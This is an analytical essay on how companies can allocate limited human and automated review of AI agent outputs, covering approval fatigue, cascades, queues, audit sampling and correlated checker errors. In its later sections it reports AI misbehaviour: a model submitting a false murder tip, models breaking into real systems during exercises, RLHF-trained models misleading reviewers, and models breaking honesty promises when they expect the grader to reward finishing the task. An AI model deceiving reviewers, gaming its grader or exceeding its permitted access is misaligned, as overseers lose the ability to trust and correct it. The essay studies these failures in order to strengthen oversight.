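The testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation for the decline, although testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. Fatigue also can't explain why testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session.

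Some users respond to constant prompts by turning them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, actions went through on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do.

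### Why people miss rare dangers

Psychologists who study visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rayed luggage, have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. They call this the low-prevalence effect. One cause is that people stop looking sooner, because looking longer has almost never turned anything up. Another is that they want stronger evidence before they report a target, because most suspicious things they have seen were harmless.

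A simple model from signal detection theory shows how strong the second cause can be. Suppose each output gives a reviewer an impression of danger, which is a number drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The average is 0 for harmless outputs and 2 for dangerous ones. If a share π of outputs is dangerous, a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should flag an output when the impression exceeds

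1 + ½·ln((1 − π)/π).

| Share of outputs that are dangerous | Dangerous outputs missed | Harmless outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 16% |
| 18% | 40% | 4% |
| 10% | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.05% |

The reviewer is equally skilled and attentive in every row. In the last row, missing 90% of the dangerous outputs gives the fewest mistakes overall, because flagging more would mostly add false alarms. The remedy is to give misses more weight. If a miss counts 99 times as much as a false alarm, the best threshold in that row returns to 1, and the reviewer misses only 16% of the dangerous outputs. But the reviewer then flags 16% of the harmless ones too, and may still stop looking too soon.

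A cascade helps by making harmful outputs more common in the reviewer's queue. In the earlier three-tier example, about 18% of the outputs that reach the experts are harmful, compared with 0.02% of all outputs. The example assumed that the experts miss 5% of these harmful outputs. If they missed 40%, as the model reviewer does when that share of outputs is harmful, the company would catch about 11 of the day's 20 harmful outputs instead of 17.

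Human review can work well when errors are common. *For the record*, a review of AI tools for clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes drafted by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

### Fewer cases with more information

Claude Code's users reject only 3% of permission prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. The higher rate suggests that people read plans, but it doesn't measure how often they catch danger, because users often reject a plan when they want a different approach. An agent presents far fewer plans than commands, and each plan gives the user more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) likewise found that prompts for single commands, the most common kind, give people the least information.

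In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of information separately. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and later asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The request itself looks fine because the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary.

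They divided 80 volunteers among four approval screens. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
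| The same facts, organized around what the action would cause | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from organizing it better is uncertain, because the adjusted estimate ranges from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. The test was also too short to cause fatigue, and unsafe requests were too common in it to show how reviewers perform when such requests are rare. Reviews with that screen took twice as long as with the basic prompt, which is practical for a company only if the earlier checks send people fewer cases.

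Showing reviewers fewer prompts without giving them more information may achieve little. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. Others saw only the ten actions that a model had referred to them, including all seven bad ones, and blocked 53.9%. They did no better even though bad actions made up 70% of their prompts instead of 39%.

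A third group first wrote rules for what the assistant could do, which reduced the average number of prompts to 10.9. This group blocked only about 40% of the bad actions. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the bad actions they were asked about. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since a participant could want the $12 travel insurance the assistant offered to buy. Yan also did not assign everyone in this group at random.

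Sessions in Yan's study lasted about 11 minutes on average, so shorter queues could not have reduced fatigue much. In longer sessions, fewer prompts should help reviewers stay attentive, as the decline among Anthropic's testers suggests. But shorter queues help more reliably by giving reviewers time to examine each case properly.

Missing material needs a separate check because nothing on the screen draws attention to it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested AI judges on clinical notes with facts removed. The judges did much better when they listed the facts from the consultation and then checked the note for each one than when they assessed the note as a whole. A company could give human reviewers a similar list, such as the tests a code change should have passed, but the study didn't test whether this helps people.

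### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Anthropic's study also shows how a company could test its own reviewers. The company would add outputs known to be harmful to the ordinary queue, make sure that approving them has no effect, and record how many the reviewers catch. It would also need to record how many harmless outputs they reject, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every harmful one.

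If reviewers catch about 80% of planted cases, measuring that rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 60 cases. With five planted cases among the invented company's 100 daily reviews, that would take 12 days. Detecting a fall from 80% early in a session to 60% later would take about 80 planted cases from each part of the session, or 32 days in total. Planted cases also make harmful outputs more common in the queue, which should itself reduce misses if reviewers learn that they will regularly find something.

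How well reviewers do depends heavily on how obvious the errors are. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts detected 29% of the errors when the rating was off by two points, 41% at three points and 55% at four. A company that tests its reviewers by planting only obvious errors will therefore overestimate how well they detect errors.

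Even carefully planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback rewards AI systems for work that looks right to people, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones people don't notice. Errors that got past a reviewer and were discovered later would make better test cases than ones that staff invent.

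A company can use the results to limit how many cases each reviewer handles in a session. Suppose that reviewers catch 80% of harmful outputs in their first 50 cases and 50% in the next 50. If the day's 100 cases include 18 harmful outputs, spread evenly, one person who reviews every case will catch about 12, while two people who review 50 each will catch about 14 between them for the same number of paid hours.

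The company should also run its automated checks on the planted cases, along with some harmless ones, to find any kinds of output on which its experts do no better than the stronger model.

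## How should a fixed review budget be divided?

A company with a fixed review budget wants to avert as much harm as possible with it. For each output, let p be the chance that it is bad, s the harm it would do if it went through, and c the cost of reviewing it. Let g be the reviewer's added chance of stopping a bad output, meaning the chance that the review stops it when nothing else would have. A review then averts p·s·g of harm on average, and the company has to choose which outputs to review so as to

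maximise Σ p·s·g

subject to Σ c ≤ B,

where both sums run over the reviewed outputs and B is the budget. The solution is to rank outputs by

p·s·g / c,

the harm averted per dollar, and review them from the top until the money runs out. If the company reviewed an output that averts $3 of harm per dollar and skipped one that averts $8, it could avert $5 more for every dollar it moved from one to the other.

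The same argument applies to tiers. If the last dollar spent on the stronger model averts $8 of harm and the last dollar spent on experts averts $3, the company should move money from experts to the stronger model. Each further dollar spent on the stronger model usually averts less harm than the one before, so its advantage shrinks as the money moves. At the best division, the last dollar averts the same amount of harm at every tier that receives any money.

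Half a review is usually worthless, so a budget can't always be divided into small amounts. Park and colleagues point out that ranking is then only an approximation, and that finding the exact best set of cases is what computer scientists call a knapsack problem. This hardly matters for a hundred $50 reviews, but it can matter when one case would use up most of the budget. Suppose a company has 100 expert hours, a one-hour case that would avert $1,000 of harm, and a 100-hour case that would avert $99,000. The short case ranks higher, at $1,000 an hour against $990, but reviewing it leaves too little time for the long one. A simple safeguard is to compare the cases chosen by ranking with the single most valuable case and choose whichever averts more harm, which always achieves at least half of the best possible total.

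Facebook has used a similar ranking for human review of posts. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a "review value" that measures the bad experiences a review prevents relative to its cost. This value can depend on how severe the violation is, how long the review will take and how many people are likely to see the post. The expected audience changes as a post spreads, so the system has to keep reordering the queue.

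Nobody knows p, s and g exactly, and some errors in estimating them do more damage than others. Park and colleagues varied their estimates of how easily a reviewer could correct each kind of mistake. When they randomly changed the underlying ratings, which run from 0 to 1, by up to 0.3, their ranking still beat ranking by risk alone in 84% of trials. Adding 0.2 to every rating erased the advantage, probably because the mistakes that were hard to correct then looked almost as correctable as the rest.

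### How much a heavy tail is worth

The gain from ranking depends on how unevenly the harm is spread. Suppose that all reviews cost the same and that expected harm follows a Pareto distribution, the simplest power law. The share of outputs with expected harm above x is then (x₀/x)^α, where x₀ is the smallest value and α is the tail exponent. The top fraction q of outputs begins at x = x₀·q^(−1/α). If α is above 1, the outputs above x hold a share (x₀/x)^(α−1) of all the harm, and substituting gives

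share of harm held by the top fraction q = q^(1 − 1/α).

The first column of results below applies this formula to the top 1%. The other two assume that the company's estimates contain random errors. "Typically off by a factor of 3" means that about two thirds of estimates are within a factor of 3 of the truth, with errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| Tail exponent | Harm in the 1% reviewed, perfect ranking | Estimates typically off by a factor of 3 | Estimates typically off by a factor of 10 |
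|---|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | 53% | 48% | 36% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 16% | 8% |
| 3 | 5% | 2% | 1.3% |

Reviewing a random 1% of outputs would cover 1% of the harm. Ranking outputs by estimated harm helps a lot when the tail is heavy, even if the estimates are very rough, because the worst outputs exceed the others by more than the typical error. But with a tail exponent α of 3 and estimates off by a factor of 10, ranking is barely better than choosing at random. Moderate errors multiply the share of harm covered by about e^(−(α−1)σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the error in the logarithm of the estimate.

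For tail exponents between 1 and 2, the range that Newman found for most power laws in nature, the top 1% accounts for at least 10% of the total. Many of the losses described earlier had exponents below 1, where the formula breaks down because the average is infinite. But a real company can lose only a limited amount. With an exponent of 0.7 and a worst case a million times as harmful as the mildest, the top 1% would account for about 90% of the harm.

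Those exponents describe losses that had already happened. Expected harm is less extreme, because nobody knows beforehand which deletion will destroy a business. The table also assumes that errors are unrelated to how dangerous an output is. If half of the harm in the top 1% comes from outputs that look safe, the company can target only the other half for review.

Dividing effort unequally helps less when cases are more alike. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) simulated 100 questions on which AI predictions varied in quality, and gave more human labels to the questions where they would reduce error most. This matched the accuracy of equal division with 18–23% fewer labels, a useful saving but far smaller than the gains in the top row of the table.

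### Spending the invented company's money

Suppose the invented company's checks are somewhat worse than in the earlier three-tier example.

| Tier | Outputs checked | Daily cost | Harmful outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check | 100,000 | $100 | 18 of 20 |
| Stronger model | 10,000 | $1,000 | 16.2 of 18 |
| Experts | 100 | $5,000 | 13 of 16.2 |

The company catches about 13 harmful outputs for $6,100 a day, or roughly $470 each. This assumes the experts catch 80% of the harmful outputs they see, a higher rate than in the approval studies described earlier.

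The average of $470 is a poor guide to the cost of the next catch. Suppose the automated check flagged 20% of all outputs instead of 10%, and these included 19 harmful ones. The stronger model would cost another $1,000 a day. If the later tiers worked as before, the company would catch 0.72 more harmful outputs a day, at about $1,400 each. Alternatively, a second expert could read all 100 cases and raise the catch rate from 80% to 90%. That would cost $5,000 and catch 1.62 more, at about $3,100 each.

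A second reader whose misses were independent of the first's would raise the rate to 96%. The lower figure of 90% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4 between the two readers' misses. The company would also have to hire more experts, because it would need 200 reviews a day.

Widening the first check therefore looks like the better use of money, but only if the stronger model can review twice as many outputs and still pass just 100 to the experts. The additional outputs have lower scores, so they may be easy to clear. If the stronger model wrongly flags the same share of them as before, the experts will receive about 185 cases. The extra expert reviews would raise the cost of each additional catch to about $7,300, so the company needs to measure how often the stronger model wrongly flags these outputs before widening the check.

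Even if the first widening works well, the company shouldn't keep widening the flagged share indefinitely. Suppose the flagged set would include 19.5 harmful outputs if it were widened to 40% of all outputs. This widening would cost another $2,000 for 0.36 more catches, or about $5,600 each, so the second reader would be the better purchase.

So far every harmful output has counted equally. If the expected harm of the 100 cases follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.5, the ten most harmful cases account for about 46% of the total. A second expert reading only those ten would cost $500 and avert nearly half as much harm as a second reading of all 100. Averting as much harm as one average catch would then cost about $670, less than half of what it would cost by widening the first check. The best use of extra money may therefore be to review a few cases much more thoroughly.

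Part of the budget should go to full reviews of cases chosen at random rather than by a ranking. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) recommends this because AI systems tend to repeat the same errors, and a smaller human budget leaves more of those errors unexamined.

### Why a few long reviews delay everything

A budget can cover all the reviews and still leave agents waiting for them. Suppose that cases reach one reviewer at random times, at an average rate of λ per hour, and that a review takes a random time S. If the reviewer takes cases in order of arrival, then

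mean wait = λ·E[S²] / (2·(1 − λ·E[S])).

E[S] is the average review time, and λ·E[S] is the share of time the reviewer is busy. E[S²], the second moment, is the average of the squared review times, and a few very long reviews can account for most of it.

If every review takes an hour and 0.8 cases arrive per hour, the average wait is two hours. If instead 99% of reviews take half an hour and 1% take 50.5 hours, the average review still takes an hour and the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, but the average wait is more than 51 hours. If review times follow a power law with an exponent of 2 or less, the second moment is infinite. The average wait then keeps growing as longer reviews turn up, even if the reviewer has plenty of spare time overall.

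Several reviewers who share a queue cope better, because short cases can move while one person is stuck on a long one. But the queue grows quickly when reviewers have almost no spare time. When Makhijani and colleagues simulated moving one of Facebook's queues to a review centre in Texas, reviewers' busy time rose from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average time to a decision rose from 189 seconds to 1,343. They used simulation because the standard formulas don't allow for changes over time in the number of posts and available reviewers.

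The company's $6,100 plan leaves its experts no spare time, so the company needs to send them fewer cases, hire more experts, or drop the lowest-ranked cases when the queue is full.

A two-hour limit on every review would cut the average wait for the reviewer above from 51 hours to about 12 minutes, but it would leave one case in a hundred undecided. Approving those cases automatically would be a mistake, because an attacker could then get an output approved by making it complicated. The reviewer could instead block them or pass them to a specialist with a separate queue. The ranking rule also suggests stopping a review when another hour on it would avert less harm than an hour on the next case.

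Ranking cases by harm averted per hour of review favours short reviews. This keeps waits down, but a long case may never be reviewed. Makhijani and colleagues tested a score that rises the longer a case waits. When waiting time counted for more, fewer cases missed their deadlines, but the most urgent ones took longer.

The threshold for sending a case to a person should also change with the length of the queue. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, which is 4 million posts a month for each reviewer. Their method estimates the avoidable loss from trusting the AI's verdict on a post, and uses the number of similar posts already waiting to judge the delay another review would cause. It sends the post to a person only if the loss outweighs the delay, so the threshold rises when reviewers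 are busy.

They prove that this works much better than relying only on AI or only on people when posts stay visible for a long time. Its excess loss grows with the square root of ℓ, the length of time posts can stay visible, while the excess loss from using only AI or only people grows in proportion to ℓ. The proof assumes that reviewers always discover the truth about a post, so it covers delay but not reviewers' mistakes.

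Another approach is to limit what enters the queue. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes controls on how fast the admitted load can grow, including waiting periods tied to the submitter's identity. Overload then leads to a declared waiting list instead of an unnoticed decline in review quality. According to the paper, such controls harm privacy and due process and may spread the burden unfairly.

### What to do with cases that are still waiting

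A harmful post does more damage with every view, so a platform has a reason to remove doubtful posts before a person reviews them. But an agent's action often does all its damage at once, so reviewing a deletion an hour later is useful only if someone can restore the data.

Holding an action prevents damage but delays the work. Suppose a typical wait costs $20 in lost work and a harmful action costs $10,000. Holding is then worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 0.2%. In the company's expert queue the average chance is 16%, so the company should hold those cases. Across all its outputs the average is 0.02%, so holding them all would cost ten times as much as it saved.

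If nobody can review a case in time, the company has to let it through or block it. Using the earlier figures, where letting a bad output through costs $10,000 and blocking a good one costs $200, blocking is cheaper whenever the chance that the output is bad exceeds about 2%.

If the company can block outputs without reviewing them, that also changes which ones are worth reviewing. The ranking rule above assumes that unreviewed outputs are released, so a review helps by stopping bad ones. When the company would otherwise block an output, a review helps by releasing it if it is good, but a careless reviewer can do harm by releasing a bad one. Lykouris and Weng account for this by measuring the benefit of a review against releasing or blocking the output without review, whichever has the lower expected loss.

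This makes a large difference when reviewers are fallible. In the earlier calculation, with a perfect expert and a $50 review, review was the best choice when the chance of harm was between 0.5% and 75%. If the expert catches only 80% of bad outputs, and never blocks a good one, the range shrinks to between 0.6% and 7%. Above 7%, blocking without review is cheaper. If the expert catches 95%, review is worthwhile up to about a 21% chance of harm.

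By this calculation, many cases in the company's expert queue shouldn't be there. Blocking all 100 would stop 16 harmful outputs instead of 13, but it would also stop 84 harmless ones. This result assumes that a false block costs $200. If a false block stopped a whole team's work and cost $2,000, it would be worth asking the 80% expert about cases with up to about a 49% chance of harm.

### The backlog of software flaws

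In the search for software security flaws, AI can detect possible flaws faster than the later tiers can handle them. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find flaws in important software with its Claude models. Outside security firms check many of the findings in open-source software before they go to maintainers, the people, often volunteers, who are responsible for each project. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for November 2, 2026, on its public dashboard.

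| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without that review | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a lower count of 217 flaws marked fixed, with another 4,866 reported to maintainers. According to *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), the 217 are the patched flaws that also have the status "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. By either count, about seven in eight or more of the reported flaws were still unfixed.

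Both figures partly reflect how recent many of the reports are. But Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), already described checking, reporting and patching as the limit on progress. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies fixing their own code moved faster, patching more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with another Anthropic tool.

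The gap between findings and fixes has continued to widen. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the ledger's totals grew by 11,813 findings and 15 fixes between early September and early November. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, and some of its criticism goes too far. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of the company's own findings, so a rise in duplicates is not evidence, as VulnCheck claims, that other people find the flaws while the findings wait.

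Under the allocation rule, spending another dollar on finding ordinary flaws prevents almost no harm if thousands are already waiting to be checked or patched. Spending it on checking or patching one of those would prevent more. Searching is still worthwhile if it finds a flaw serious enough to go straight to the front of the queue.

Anthropic has sent some reports directly to maintainers without outside review, often at the maintainers' request. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, and offers projects free scans. Skipping outside review clears the reviewers' backlog but moves the work to the maintainers, who have even less time. Maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from the scanner were not vulnerabilities.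 They rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. The outside firms had confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, though that figure includes real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix.

The maintainers can't ignore the scanner, because it also found one of curl's worst flaws in a long time. Since October 26, curl has reserved its private reporting process for flaws of high or critical severity. People must report lesser ones in public, where anyone can help assess them. More than 90% of the reports in recent years were quick to identify as below high severity, so the change should free a lot of the maintainers' time.

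Sorting by severity works only if the ratings distinguish between flaws. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Claude's ratings would therefore give a maintainer little help in deciding which reports to review first.

### When nobody can estimate the stakes

Estimating the harm from each output separately may be unrealistic. Even the two reviewers described earlier, who rated the severity of past AI incidents, agreed only weakly. A company can instead estimate the stakes once for each category of action, such as deleting data, moving money, changing who has access to a system or sending information outside the company. These estimates can be rough. In the table of Pareto shares, with an exponent of 1.16, ranking by estimates that were typically off by a factor of 10 still gave about two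 thirds of the benefit of a perfect ranking.

The categories should depend on what an action can reach as well as what it does. A rule for all deletions would treat deleting a temporary folder the same as deleting a customer database, while a rule for deletions in live systems would distinguish between them. The agent's credentials often show what it can reach, so the system can apply such a rule without understanding the agent's purpose.

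Categories can still contain too many cases to review, such as the 800 irreversible outputs a day estimated earlier. The company could reduce that number by making more actions reversible. Suppose a wrongful deletion costs $1 million, but the storage system keeps deleted data for a week. If someone notices 99% of wrongful deletions within the week and restoring the data costs $500, the expected harm per wrongful deletion falls to about $10,500. An expert who caught 80% of wrongful deletions would reduce it only to $200,000, and would have to review every deletion.

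A company can also limit how much harm one action can do, for example by capping payments or giving each agent access to only one customer's records. If harm has a tail exponent of 0.7, reducing the largest possible loss to a tenth roughly halves the total expected harm, even without any reviews. The limits need to cover an agent's combined actions over a whole day as well as each action, because otherwise a hundred small payments could do as much damage as one large one.

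Some actions remain irreversible whatever the company does. The company can change a leaked password, but nobody can make a recipient forget a patient's medical record. The company's 100 daily expert reviews are therefore better used on actions that send confidential information outside the company than on deletions of files it can restore.

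## How can dangerous outputs that look safe be found?

Ranking outputs for review requires an estimate of how likely each one is to be harmful, and for most outputs that estimate comes from the automated check. When the check gives a harmful output a high-confidence rating of safe, the output goes through without expert review, and the company learns nothing from the mistake. In the budget example, the check cleared 90,000 outputs a day, two of them harmful. If a new kind of harmful output appeared and the check cleared 50 of those a day too, the experts' queue would look the same. The company would still think it was catching 13 of 20 harmful outputs, when it was catching 13 of 70.

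When checks miss a dangerous output, a developer may hear about it from outsiders late or never. In July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18 the model filled in the site's form, indicating that it might have information about one of the murders. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days after the model filled in the form.

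Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. The spam label kept the tip away from investigators, but it also meant nobody outside Anthropic was likely to complain. Agents routinely fill in forms on web pages, so to flag this case, a check would have had to detect that the form asked for evidence about a homicide and that the model had none. The invented company would produce 8.1 million outputs in 81 days.

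### Models share blind spots

Using one model to check another catches fewer mistakes when both make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that they often do. The paper compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 349 models on 12,032 questions from another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random guessing among the wrong answers would have given 33% and 13%.

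Suppose a judge approves an answer whenever it matches the judge's own, and the judge gets wrong half of the questions that the first model gets wrong. If the two models' wrong answers matched only by chance, as in the 33% case, the judge would approve about 17% of the first model's errors. If they matched 60% of the time, it would approve 30%.

Choosing a judge from another company helped little. On the first leaderboard, after allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only about two percentage points more often than models from different companies. Accuracy had a larger effect, with more accurate pairs having more errors in common. Some of that may come from mistakes in the answer key, because where the key is wrong, accurate models will agree on the right answer and the leaderboard will count it as a shared error.

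Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two checks that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of cases. If they match on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. This equals the correlation ρ used earlier when both checks give good-or-bad verdicts and have equal error rates. In that earlier discussion, a ρ of 0.5 removed much of the benefit of a second check. The full measure also uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

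Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, 39 other models' written answers to 8,707 questions. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%. In a separate comparison of 130 models, models from different developers made more similar mistakes the more capable they were.

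These models are all weaker than current ones, and neither study measured how often two checks clear the same dangerous action. Better models make fewer mistakes overall, so upgrading both the agent and its checker may well reduce the number of misses, but the remaining misses will probably be harder for another model to find.

### The outputs change

A check may be reliable on the kinds of output its developers tested but give confident wrong answers on a new kind. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), a probe almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, with an AUROC of 0.993. The same probe did no better than chance on a model whose errors had become more convincing through an ordinary training method.

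Confidence scores are little help in finding these outputs. A classifier learns a boundary that separates the examples it has seen, and an unfamiliar output can fall far from that boundary on either side, so the classifier can be confident and wrong. For the same reason, the guarantees described earlier for accepted cases hold only while new outputs resemble the calibration set.

Developers of frontier models have also failed to anticipate new situations. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security exercises that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. Its pre-release tests hadn't revealed misalignment this severe. Those tests had never included a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no intended solution within its scope. Anthropic has since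 added such a case but expects that other gaps remain.

A company can anticipate some changes. If it gives its agents access to a payment system, it knows the check's measured error rates don't cover payments, so it can send the first few hundred payments to experts instead of waiting for the check to flag one as uncertain.

### Training rewards whatever gets past the check

Developers often use automated checks to train models as well as to oversee them. Training makes the bad outputs that a check catches rarer, because they earn a low reward, but the ones it misses earn a high reward. In an invented example, the check catches 95% of obvious faults and 20% of subtle ones, and training removes nine tenths of the obvious faults.

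| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious faults | 900 | 90 |
| Subtle faults | 100 | 100 |
| Faults the check misses | 125 | 85 |
| Share of faults missed | 12.5% | 44% |

Training reduced the number of faults that get through, but an estimate of how many remain would be far too low if it used the 12.5% miss rate measured before training. If training also made subtle faults more common, it could increase the total number of misses.

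Wen and colleagues tested this with human reviewers. They trained two language models of about 7 billion parameters each, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for outputs that people, or a model imitating them, would rate highly. Reviewers had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program.

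After the models' training, reviewers approved more outputs, although the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that reviewers approved rose from 41% to 65% on the passages, and by 18 percentage points on the programs. Wen and colleagues call these approvals false positives, because the reviewer wrongly answers "correct", but for an overseer they are false negatives. The models were small and are now old, and reviewers with more time might have done better. But if a company tried to have people review everything, most outputs would get only short reviews.

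Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied a more general form of the problem in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader, the process that scores its outputs, will reward. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one that shares the developer's aims, so ordinary tests can't be used to distinguish them.

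To separate the two, the researchers trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership preferred finishing the task. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task in which they could keep a promise to be honest or break it to finish the work.

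| Version from OpenAI's o3 training run | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The later version's 87% was close to its rate before it had seen any of the documents, so the documents about finishing the task didn't make it less honest. The 9% is more informative because it suggests that the model's honesty depended largely on what it expected the grader to reward.

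Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader on trivial style choices, such as which quotation marks to use, though the strength of this trend varied between tests. The versions came from partway through a training run without safety training, and o3 is an old model, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to released models. Højmark and colleagues still expect the problem to grow as developers do more reinforcement learning.

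A model's long record of passing a check is weak evidence about its outputs in cases where the check is wrong or absent. A company therefore needs a way to measure how often it misses dangerous outputs, without also using that measure as a training reward.

### Audit samples and the rule of three

An audit sample is a set of outputs drawn at random for full review, regardless of their results on the cheap checks. Because the checks don't influence which outputs reviewers see, the sample can include dangerous outputs that the checks confidently rated safe.

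Suppose that reviewers examine n randomly chosen outputs that the check cleared, and find nothing harmful. The upper bound given earlier for n cases without an error, 1 − δ^(1/n), applies here too. At 95% confidence δ is 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the bound on the share of cleared outputs that are harmful is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 1 − e^(−3/n) ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if the company reviews 3,000 of its cleared outputs and finds none harmful, it can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1 in 1,000 of all its cleared outputs is harmful.

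That would still allow 90 harmful outputs a day among the 90,000 that the company's check clears. The check flags 18 harmful outputs a day, so the audit couldn't rule out that the check was missing 90 of 108, or 83%. Those 3,000 reviews would cost $150,000 and take all of the experts' time for 30 days.

The method is much weaker against rarer failures. A failure that occurs once in a million outputs would happen about every ten days at this company, but a sample of 3,000 would have only a 0.3% chance of including one. To bound the rate at one in a million, the company would need to review 3 million outputs and find no failures, which would cost $150 million and take 82 years.

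The bound also assumes that auditors recognize every harmful output they see. If they recognize only a share d, the bound after n clean reviews rises to about 3/(n·d). With 3,000 clean reviews, it would be 1 in 800 if auditors recognized 80% of harmful outputs, and about 1 in 136 if they did as badly as Anthropic's testers, who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. Auditors are especially likely to miss harmful outputs because audit samples contain so few of them. To estimate d, the company needs to test auditors with planted errors.

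Small audits are better at revealing that a check has broken down. If some change made 1% of the cleared outputs harmful, 300 random reviews would have a 95% chance of including at least one harmful output. With ten audits a day, which would take a tenth of its experts' time, the company would expect to find the first after about ten days. Without the audits, it would learn of the problem much later, from a complaint, or not at all.

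### Sampling some outputs more often than others

A company can use its audits better by sampling dangerous kinds of output more often, as long as it records each output's probability of being selected. Suppose it has cleared 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are deletions in live systems. Experts review 50 of the deletions and 99 of the other 9,900 outputs. They find one harmful deletion and two other harmful outputs.

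Each reviewed deletion had a 1 in 2 chance of selection and should count twice, while each of the other reviewed outputs had a 1 in 100 chance and should count 100 times. The 149 reviews found three harmful outputs, one deletion and two others, so the estimate for the whole set is 2 harmful deletions and 200 other harmful outputs. Scaling up the three without these weights gives a similar total, about 200, but suggests that a third of the harmful outputs are deletions, when the weighted estimate is about 1%.

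In general, if y_i is the harm done by output i and π_i is its probability of selection,

estimated total harm = Σ y_i / π_i,

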